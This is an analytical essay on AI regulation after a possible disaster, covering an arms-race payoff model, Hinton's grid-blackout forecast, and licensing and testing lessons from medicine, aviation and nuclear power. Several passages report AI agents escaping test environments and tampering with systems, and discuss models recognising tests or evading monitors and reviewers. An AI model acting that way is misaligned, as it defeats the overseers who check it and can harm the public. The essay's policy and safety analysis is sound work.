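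An AI disaster might also look more like the Equifax breach of 2017, when hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from a credit-reporting company. Congress held hearings and made it free to freeze credit records, but it didn't pass a general law on data security. The harm was spread thinly, and most of the people whose data was taken never saw any effect. A wave of AI-enabled fraud could cost more than an oil spill and still lead to less legislation.

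These cases make the executive's prediction look too confident. Regulation after an AI disaster would depend on whether good proposals already existed and whether their opponents were strong enough to stop them, and people can work on both beforehand. Laws passed quickly may also be too narrow. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, for example, the first law passed would probably be about power grids. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify each other of accidents years before they agreed on preventing them.

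Examples like these probably overstate how often disasters lead to laws, because people remember the disasters that changed something.

### Why the race might continue anyway

Tan's argument rests on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all the mental work people can. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. What each receives depends on five quantities:

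- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- π is the probability that it does.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player if the system is not safe.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.

The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, because the follower suffers from the leader's mistake as much as the leader does. It therefore cancels out when a player compares the payoffs to decide whether to lead or follow, leaving a difference of (1 − 2S)πV − I.

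Suppose AGI is worth 100, it has an 80% chance of being safe, the leader spends 10, and the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 70 |

In the second and third rows both players expect to lose heavily, yet leading is still better than following by exactly 70. With the cost of catastrophe at 1,000, leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect a profit only if it is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the cost doubles to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower limit stays where it was, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (Tan's proof subtracts the two limits in the wrong order,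 but the conclusion holds once the sign is corrected.)

On this account, both players learn from a warning shot that a catastrophe would do more harm than they thought, but they race on regardless and can even speed up. Suppose each player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The advantage of leading then grows from 70 to 170 if the harm is set at 1,000, and to 270 if it is set at 2,000. The more a player fears the disaster, the more it wants to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful. Hinton told Kennedy that he was not convinced by a real version of this reasoning, that Anthropic should press on in case China gets there first.

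### What the race model assumes

Several assumptions carry this result, and some of them are doubtful for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

The argument works only if the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, if the follower received more than about 44% of the value, leading would no longer be the better choice. Tan therefore suggests treaties that share the profits of AGI. The winner-takes-nearly-all assumption is more realistic for a superintelligent system that dominates every rival than for today's AI business, where several companies sell similar models.

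The catastrophe also has to hurt both players equally, whoever causes it. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the harm from war still counts in its decision and discourages a first strike. A survivable AI accident would probably hurt the company responsible more than its competitors, because that company would face lawsuits and lose customers. This extra harm would not cancel out, so each company would have a reason to be careful.

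If an angry public shut down the whole industry, as Russell predicts, the careful companies would lose their investment along with the careless one, so again the careless company would be at no disadvantage. His appeal to investors is sound for the industry as a whole, but a single company in a race has much less reason to act on it.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. A real one would surely also lower people's estimate of the chance that AGI works safely. The leader gains only if AGI works safely, so a lower estimate can slow the race even in Tan's model. But the estimate would have to fall very far, from 80% to 10% in the example, before leading lost its advantage.

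The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway. Comparing only leading with following leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If the only question is whether to deploy now, both players then get zero, which is much better than −130. A player who was sure that the other would hold back would therefore hold back too. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, similarly concludes that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their study describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side has to assume that the other is accelerating.

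That may describe the United States and China fairly, but it is a claim about what the players believe, which the algebra can't establish. There is some evidence that it isn't true of the companies. Gardels reports Russell as saying that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to. If they meant it, their problem is trust, and a disaster might help by convincing each that the others were frightened too. They would still need some way to check on each other. Tan expects such checks to calm a race early on but to cause a sprint near the end, when a player learns that its rival is about to win.

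Liability changes the result because only the leader pays it. In Tan's scheme, a developer deposits money before deployment and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Under that rule, in the example where the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, following becomes the better choice once the deposit exceeds 350, because a 20% chance of losing 350 cancels the leader's advantage of 70. If the leader forfeits the deposit for certain, as the paper's text describes, anything over 70 is enough.

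Tan's own target for the deposit is much higher, at twice what the catastrophe would cost one player, and is meant to make the leader take both players' losses into account. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe. A player who expected total dominance might also gladly forfeit its deposit, though smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments. The scheme also needs an authority that both players obey, which two American companies have but the United States and China do not.

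Tan allows that a warning shot would matter if it led regulators to impose liability or profit-sharing. The model is therefore consistent with the unnamed executive's view, and it supports his claim that companies would not stop by themselves. It does not address whether governments would act.

### Hinton's prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, went further than Russell in November 2026 and predicted when the disaster would come. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told *The Guardian*, adding that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Landymore (2026) quotes the interview in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* and explains that Hinton did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident.

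Hinton had in mind an attack on the power supply that "causes a massive brownout", carried out by AI systems acting alone or by people using them. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) lists a separate scenario in which the financial system is down for a week. Hinton thought the world could recover from such an event, and that it would make leaders take notice, or at least "world leaders other than Trump". He was concerned partly because of a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked or tampered with government and company systems.

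In the Channel 4 News interview published on 20 November, Hinton told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were putting far too little effort into preventing it. He wanted to slow development down. For him, then, the blackout would be a warning shot in the strict sense, a recoverable disaster that draws attention to a worse one.

Hinton's prediction is unusually easy to check because its period ends with 2027. But he gave no probability, and it isn't clear how large a blackout would have to be to count. AI agents that can break into company systems make the scenario more plausible than it was a year earlier. Still, keeping a large part of a power grid down is much harder than entering a computer network, and Hinton's expertise is in neural networks, not electricity supply.

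Even a successful attack might not produce the reaction he expects. Investigators might need months to find out whether an AI system had acted on its own. If a hostile government or criminal gang had directed it, the public would probably blame that government or gang, and politicians might respond with sanctions or better cyber defences rather than regulate AI developers. A blackout could have several plausible causes, and every AI company would have a reason to favour one that didn't involve its product.

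### Small failures and irreversible ones

Most failures of automated systems do limited damage, and people can learn from them without waiting for a catastrophe. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order helped cause the flash crash, in which American share prices fell by about 9% during the day and recovered most of the loss within the hour. About five weeks later, without any deaths to prompt it, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. If AI develops this way, through frequent failures and repairs, the hope for a useful disaster and the fear of a ruinous one are both irrelevant.

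Tan gives a reason why small failures could teach people about large ones. Survivable and existential disasters would both come from the same fault, a system whose goals differ from what people want, so safety work that prevents one kind should make the other less likely too. This is plausible for systems of similar ability, but less reassuring if a weak system makes its mistakes openly and a stronger one can hide them.

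Russell thinks learning by trial and error eventually stops working. He compared living with AI more powerful than people to boarding a plane that takes off and never lands, with the whole world on board. "It has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before," he told Whitworth. He expects safe superintelligent AI to be possible, but only through a difficult technical route that companies are not taking.

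In the podcast that Gardels describes, Russell distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier, less visible one, when too little time is left to solve the problem of control before that happens. Most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has passed. If they are right, a warning shot that everyone survived could still come too late, unless governments used it to slow development.

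The flash crash and the plane are both fair comparisons, but for different kinds of failure. A faulty trading system can be switched off and fixed by the next morning, but an engineered virus can't be recalled. The executive's hope that a Chernobyl-scale event is the best case holds only if that event comes before an irreversible disaster and while there is still time to respond, and he had no control over either condition.

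### Who is telling the story

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole discussion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argues that the AI industry imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. He wrote it after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ball noticed that the claims were years old and that journalists hardly questioned where they came from. He thinks companies have exploited old stories about intelligent machines, and weak public criticism of technology, to present their founders as geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. He thinks the real counter-argument is against this framing, and that disputing how likely AI is to destroy humanity misses the point.

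The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball cites, makes a related complaint in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She calls the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* offers some evidence that governments listened. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the wording of an open letter about extinction. The timing fits the idea that industry set the agenda, but it fits equally well with officials reacting to what ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could do.

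Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, support part of Ball's argument but apply it more widely. They compared one manifesto-style text from each of three groups: people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that each group tends to describe the future of AI as already fixed, which makes other policies seem pointless. They consider some of the critics fatalistic too, because those critics think the harms are too deeply rooted for reform to work. Because the study covers only three texts, it can show how these stories differ but not how much any of them influenced a law.

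The claim that *only* a disaster will make governments act is a good example of what Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, because it implies that politicians have no control over something they could decide tomorrow.

But Ball's account of the industry is too simple. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the worries "made up", according to Martindale, and the US president and Chinese authorities also dismissed them. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, so a company can profit from denying the danger as well as from advertising it. Some of the warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Russell is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. A person's motive for warning of a danger also doesn't show whether the danger is real.

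In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He says governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Governments could apply this by asking who would gain from each proposed rule. A licence that only the three richest companies could afford would deserve suspicion even if the danger were real.

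Ball's criticism weakens the unnamed executive's remark more than Hinton's prediction. Calling a disaster with thousands of deaths the best case makes sense only to someone who already believes that the likely alternative is far worse, and here that belief comes second-hand from a man whose business was building the technology. Taking the risk of a blackout caused by AI agents seriously requires no such belief. Engineers can study how an attacker would get into a grid and what would limit the damage, and a government could act on their findings without an opinion on human extinction.

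## Licensing in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

A government that wants to act before a disaster has to decide whether companies must prove that their products are safe or others must prove that they are dangerous. Companies can sell most products until somebody shows that they are dangerous. In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, which Russell and Zhang held up as models, companies must first convince an authority that their products are safe. The three industries use quite different kinds of evidence to do this.

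### What a company has to prove

A company with a new drug first tests it on animals, then asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. In phase 1, the company looks for side effects and a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, it checks whether the drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular illness. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. The evidence is mainly statistical, and the FDA sometimes approves drugs that nobody fully understands.

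Aircraft makers rely more on engineering analysis. The maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settle which rules apply to a design and how the maker will show that the design meets each one. The maker then supplies calculations, simulations and the results of ground and flight tests. If these satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory and each aircraft need separate approvals.

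A nuclear licence covers one plant on one site. Under the older American procedure, the owner applies for a construction permit and later for an operating licence; a newer procedure combines the two. The application includes an analysis of possible accidents, which the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an independent advisory committee examine. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public. Congress never defined that phrase and left its meaning to the regulator, as NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, explains.

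According to the same history, reactor licensing began before anyone could calculate the chance of an accident. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor told Congress that safety depended on recognising every possible accident, making each one improbable, and using containment and distance to protect people if one happened anyway. Reviewers assumed bad conditions and checked that the plant would withstand them. There was no method for estimating the risk of a whole reactor until 1975, when dozens of American plants were already running. So an authority can start licensing a technology before it can calculate the risk, provided it can describe the possible accidents.

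### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it without prescription as a sedative. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). By then the drug was on sale in much of Europe.

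Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago* that the application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, as one of her first assignments. Congress had required evidence of safety since 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Kelsey thought the studies were incomplete and repeatedly asked for more data. Each time she found the application inadequate, the review period started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Richardson-Merrell about it and requested evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors and kept pressing for a decision. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects,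 and Grünenthal took it off the German market. Richardson-Merrell later withdrew its application.

When Kelsey first withheld approval of thalidomide, she did not know that it caused birth defects. She only had to find that the company had not shown it to be safe. If the regulator had had to prove harm, it would have been more than a year before she had grounds to block the drug. This is the best argument for Russell's position, because AI regulators are also unlikely to know in advance which harm they are preventing.

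She did not keep the drug out of the country entirely. The law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for trials, with almost no supervision, and Richardson-Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected American births at about 17, some from these samples and some from drugs bought abroad. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. AI companies can also put a model into use before its public release, for example through previews for selected customers or use by their own staff, so a licence that covered only public release would leave the same kind of gap.

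Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first about prices and marketing. His bill was in trouble until July 1962, when a newspaper story about Kelsey made the near miss famous. Congress then moved quickly, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, as the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* records. The law made several changes:

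- Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, in addition to the existing evidence of safety, as the historian John Swann explains in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.
- The FDA had to approve a drug before it went on sale. Silence no longer counted as consent.
- Doctors running trials had to get patients' consent, with some exceptions, and the FDA gained control over the trials themselves.
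- Companies had to report side effects after approval.

The best-known change, requiring proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's supporters had wanted that rule for other reasons and used the thalidomide scandal to pass it. The new rules on trials, however, did address the harm that had occurred in the United States.

The thalidomide case only partly supports the unnamed executive's view that governments act only after a disaster. The United States tightened its drug law after a catastrophe that mostly harmed people in other countries, and a reviewer using the older, weaker law had already protected Americans from most of it. But the older law had also followed a disaster, and Kefauver's bill would probably have failed or passed in a much weaker form without the news from Europe.

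### How safe is safe enough?

Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks case by case, while aviation and nuclear regulators have published numerical risk targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failures of an airliner's systems by the severity of their effects and allows the most severe only at extremely low rates.

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour |
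|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the last figure. They wanted fewer than one fatal accident from system failures in every 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause such an accident on a large aircraft, so they limited each one to a hundredth of that rate.

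The number is guidance. The binding rule is that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. A good calculation isn't enough to pass, because its inputs are uncertain, so the FAA also wants engineering judgment.

In 1986, the NRC adopted goals that compare nuclear risk with the other risks people face. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. If the chance of dying in other accidents is about 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit is 1 in 2 million. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

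The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. A 1983 version of the goals also said that a large-scale melting of the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The 1986 statement left out that target, although by 1998 the commission was treating it as a subsidiary objective (NRC, 1998). Tanit Koch's version of Russell's argument, in which society accepts one nuclear meltdown in a million years, therefore matches the American figure for a large release rather than the one for a meltdown, which is 100 times less strict.

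Regulators do not grant a licence on the basis of any of these goals alone, and the historical record suggests why. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had a major core melt, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American goal of one in 10,000, though that goal never applied to Soviet or Japanese plants. Five events are too few for a precise rate, but they are a reason to distrust very small risk estimates that come only from calculation.

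### When the maker does the checking

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under these rules, and two of the planes then crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing also added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On each flight, MCAS read the nose's angle from only one of two sensors. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

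The rule against single faults should have prevented this, but it applies only to catastrophic failures. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS within seconds, so it rated the failure "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" at worst. As a result, airlines could fly an aircraft that one faulty sensor could bring down. Late in development, Boeing also gave the software much more power to move the tail, and not all the FAA engineers working on the safety assessment knew about the change.

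Boeing itself did much of the checking for the 737 MAX's certification. American law lets the FAA delegate this work to the manufacturer's employees, partly because the agency has too few specialists. By the end of the programme, Boeing was responsible for nearly 90% of the certification plans. Some of the employees acting for the FAA reported to managers who wanted the aircraft finished on time and without new simulator training for pilots, which customers would have had to pay for.

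After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. So having more than one national authority was useful, even though the countries had relied on the same American certificate.

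Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020. As Congress had instructed, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 emphasising that applicants must document failure modes and how quickly they expect pilots to respond, which is where the MAX assessment had gone wrong.

AI developers face a stronger version of the same conflict of interest. They usually rate for themselves how dangerous a model is, and that rating determines which precautions they take. Putting the burden of proof on developers does little good if they also judge whether they have met it. An authority would need enough expertise of its own to challenge the rating, because a wrong rating can make all the later tests irrelevant.

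### What an AI developer would have to show

Suppose a regulator adopted the aviation target for an AI agent, and allowed no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of use. The most direct evidence would be a long test without such a failure. If the true rate of failure is *p* per hour and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is about e^(−pn). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, that chance must be 5% or less, which requires

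n ≥ 3/p

If *p* is one in a billion, the developer needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. One failure during that time would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

A developer can test software faster by running many copies at once. A million copies would finish in about four months, and at a dollar an hour per copy the test would cost $3 billion. But the result would be of little use unless the test tasks resembled real ones and the agents behaved as they would outside the test. The developer would also have to repeat the test after any update that might change the agent's behaviour.

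Instead of flying for three billion hours, aircraft makers break a catastrophe down into smaller failures that they can measure. If a crash requires three independent faults, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being present in a given hour, the chance of all three being present together is one in a billion. A few thousand hours of testing can support each one-in-1,000 figure.

An AI developer could try the same approach. Say an agent attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of 1,000, a monitoring system misses one attempt in 100, and a human reviewer misses one in ten of those that remain. The chance of harm is then one in a million per task. (An agent that handles ten million tasks a day would still cause harm ten times a day, so the target has to reflect how widely people use the system.)

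This arithmetic depends on the safeguards failing independently. If 1% of the harmful attempts are of a kind that fools both the monitor and the reviewer, the chance rises to about one in 91,000, which is 11 times worse. Aviation engineers also look for such common causes, such as a pipe whose rupture would disable two hydraulic systems. Common causes may be harder to rule out in AI because an AI system, unlike a pipe, may learn what its inspectors are looking for.

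Multiplying failure probabilities doesn't work well for complex aircraft software either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible when nobody can list all the states a system could be in. It lets makers rely partly on a disciplined development process, in which they write down what the software must do and then check that the design meets each requirement. A neural network acquires most of its behaviour in training, so there is no similar list of requirements to check it against line by line.

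### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not cause a serious cyberattack when customers use it for office work". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or analysis. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

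The format suits AI because it doesn't prescribe one kind of test. A developer might argue that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm, or that it can but safeguards would stop it. The developer might also argue that the model has no tendency to cause that harm, which is much harder to show.

AI lacks an accepted model of failure, an agreed account of how a system goes wrong, how often, and under what conditions. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how valves stick, and they can list the ways a reactor's cooling might fail and give reasons for thinking the list is nearly complete. Nobody can do that for a frontier model. A safety case for one may convincingly rule out ten dangers and still be worth little, because there is no evidence for its unstated assumption that no others exist.

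The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, compared five leading companies' safety documents with risk assessment in mature fields. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) found that the documents fell short, and pointed out that in those fields the system being assessed cannot actively undermine the assessment. MIRI's standard is very demanding because it is meant to prevent human extinction, but its point about assessment also applies to lesser disasters if a model can recognise a test.

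One partial solution is to assume the worst, as the early reactor reviewers did. An AI developer could assume that its model will try to do harm, then show that limited access and human monitoring would keep the damage small. The developer can make this argument without a theory of why models misbehave, but only if the safeguards work against a capable adversary. The argument is useless for a model whose files anyone can download.

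Safety cases can also be badly prepared. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company is likely to make the same assumption about a product it wants to sell.

### Calls to copy the nuclear industry

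David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and overseen safety reports on 12 model launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He argued that trial and error had served OpenAI well but no longer worked as the technology grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to have several layers of protection and to plan slowly, so that one human mistake could not lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

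A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reports that Robinson wanted to go deeper than particular rules or new laws and talk about company culture. His proposal is therefore compatible with Russell's but doesn't depend on it. Some coverage made Robinson's proposal sound like a call for licensing, including the headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

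Robinson has more authority on how OpenAI worked than on how nuclear plants work. He also complained that the industry has not defined alignment, the training of AI to respect human values. If he is right, extra layers of protection are easier to ask for than proof that a model is aligned, because an outsider can at least check that the layers exist.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. That week it also shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's safety tests. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but it had set the tests itself and could have launched anyway.

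In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in October 2026, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj wants AI companies to act together. He describes them as hostages of one another, since one reckless release can push the rest to follow. He thinks they could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, before an accident ruins their reputation or brings lawsuits. He still considers government regulation essential, and it probably is, since even INPO, the American nuclear operators' inspection body, is backed by a strong regulator. INPO was also a response to Three Mile Island, so it is an odd precedent for acting before an accident.

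Anthropic has proposed something closer to licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a government testing regime modelled on the FAA.

### Objections to licensing AI

A common objection to licensing AI is that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify. The FDA approves a drug for a specific illness, while people use the same model to write poems, diagnose patients and run servers. One reply is to license the risky uses separately, so that a hospital's diagnostic system needs approval but a poetry assistant doesn't. Drug approval already allows some flexibility, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for illnesses the approval doesn't cover.

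That reply doesn't cover harms that depend more on the model than on the customer's purpose, such as help with building a biological weapon. A reactor licence is the better comparison for those harms. The NRC asks what the worst accidents would be and what would limit them, without asking what people will do with the electricity. An authority could ask an AI developer the same questions about a short list of severe harms.

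Delay is a more serious problem because it harms people who would have benefited. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterward. He blamed the law for most of the drop. Critics replied that some of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked and that the decline had begun before 1962. Patients probably did lose some good medicines. Congress later let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the typical review became much shorter.

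For AI, how much people lose by waiting for a review depends on what they can use in the meantime. If a review takes three months and the developer keeps working on its next model, customers are always three months behind, but progress doesn't slow. They lose only the difference between the new model and the one they already have. They would lose more if the licence also covered models that developers use internally for research, because the delays could then add up.

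Approval may also favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. The usual reply is to apply the rules only to the most capable models, which few small firms can build. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi made a similar point in response to critics who said a bill on catastrophic AI risks would kill open models. He said that in practice it put no restrictions on open models and expensive requirements on the large closed labs, though he admitted he hadn't read the bill yet. If he was right, the bill spared small developers but didn't cover open models, which nobody can recall after release. Requiring a licence for all highly capable models would cover open models too, but would make some open releases impossible. Fees are easier to fix. For example, the FDA can waive its application fee for a small company's first drug.

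Bhatia's objection about speed is strongest for updates. Developers release them far more often than Boeing designs an aircraft, and fully reviewing each one would be unworkable. Other industries match the review to the size of the change. An aircraft maker can amend an existing type certificate, and a reactor's owner can make minor modifications without prior approval. None of the three industries relies on a one-time certificate, the practice that worried Tabassi. Drug companies must report side effects after approval, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant.

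The 737 MAX shows the danger of lighter reviews. Boeing certified it as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so it did not have to meet some newer requirements. Small changes are even harder to identify in AI, because a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't expect. A regulator could require the same set of tests after every update, and a full review whenever the results changed by more than an agreed amount. Someone would first have to develop those tests and agree on the amount. The Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's plan for governing frontier AI and found that the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies mostly did not exist yet.

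## What tests before release can show about AI agents

A licence or a safety case for an AI agent would depend heavily on tests, and two of the Singapore panellists, Elham Tabassi and Ya-Qin Zhang, doubted that current tests are good enough. Developers can find many faults by testing an agent before release, but estimating how often it will fail in real use is much harder.

### From exam questions to simulated workplaces

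A question-and-answer benchmark works like a school exam. Testers write hundreds or thousands of questions with an answer key, put the questions to the model and report the percentage it gets right. Every model gets the same questions, and a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. Other people can repeat the test cheaply and check the marking. It's clear what the model did, though the score can still mislead if, for example, the questions were in its training data.

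Testers have to build an imitation of the place where an agent will work. One part of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, has a simulated customer and a database of airline bookings. If the agent cancels the wrong flight early on, the database and the rest of the conversation change, so two attempts at the same task may soon have little in common. Testers also can't judge an attempt by its result alone, because an agent might end up with the right booking after skipping the identity check, or after charging the customer twice and refunding one payment.

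These imitations are hard to build correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks they checked. Jobs as long as those Zhang described are also hard to mark. A thousand test runs of 2,000 steps each produce two million actions. People can't read that many, so testers often use another AI model to look for mistakes, but that model also makes mistakes.

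Long jobs also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it would score 98% on a benchmark of 20-step tasks but finish a 2,000-step job without a mistake only about 13.5% of the time (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135). The table shows how much more often the agent would succeed if it repaired some of its errors.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance of finishing 2,000 steps with no error left |
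|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Half | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

For long jobs, then, testers need to know how well an agent recovers from its mistakes, which they can hardly learn from short tasks.

The errors may not be independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions may get many steps wrong in a row. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step makes two errors per 2,000-step job on average. If the errors came in batches of 20, the accuracy per step would be the same, but a customer would get about 90% of jobs back with no errors and the rest badly wrong.

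### More accurate, but only slightly more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure what a single accuracy score leaves out. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, changed details such as date formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

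The repeated attempts allowed them to measure consistency. If an agent completes a task a fraction *p* of the time, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both 80% accurate can therefore score differently. An agent that always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth scores 1, while an agent that completes every task four times out of five scores 0.36. A company could keep the first agent away from the task it can't do. The second has no task it can safely do alone, and its chance of completing any given task five times in a row is only 33%.

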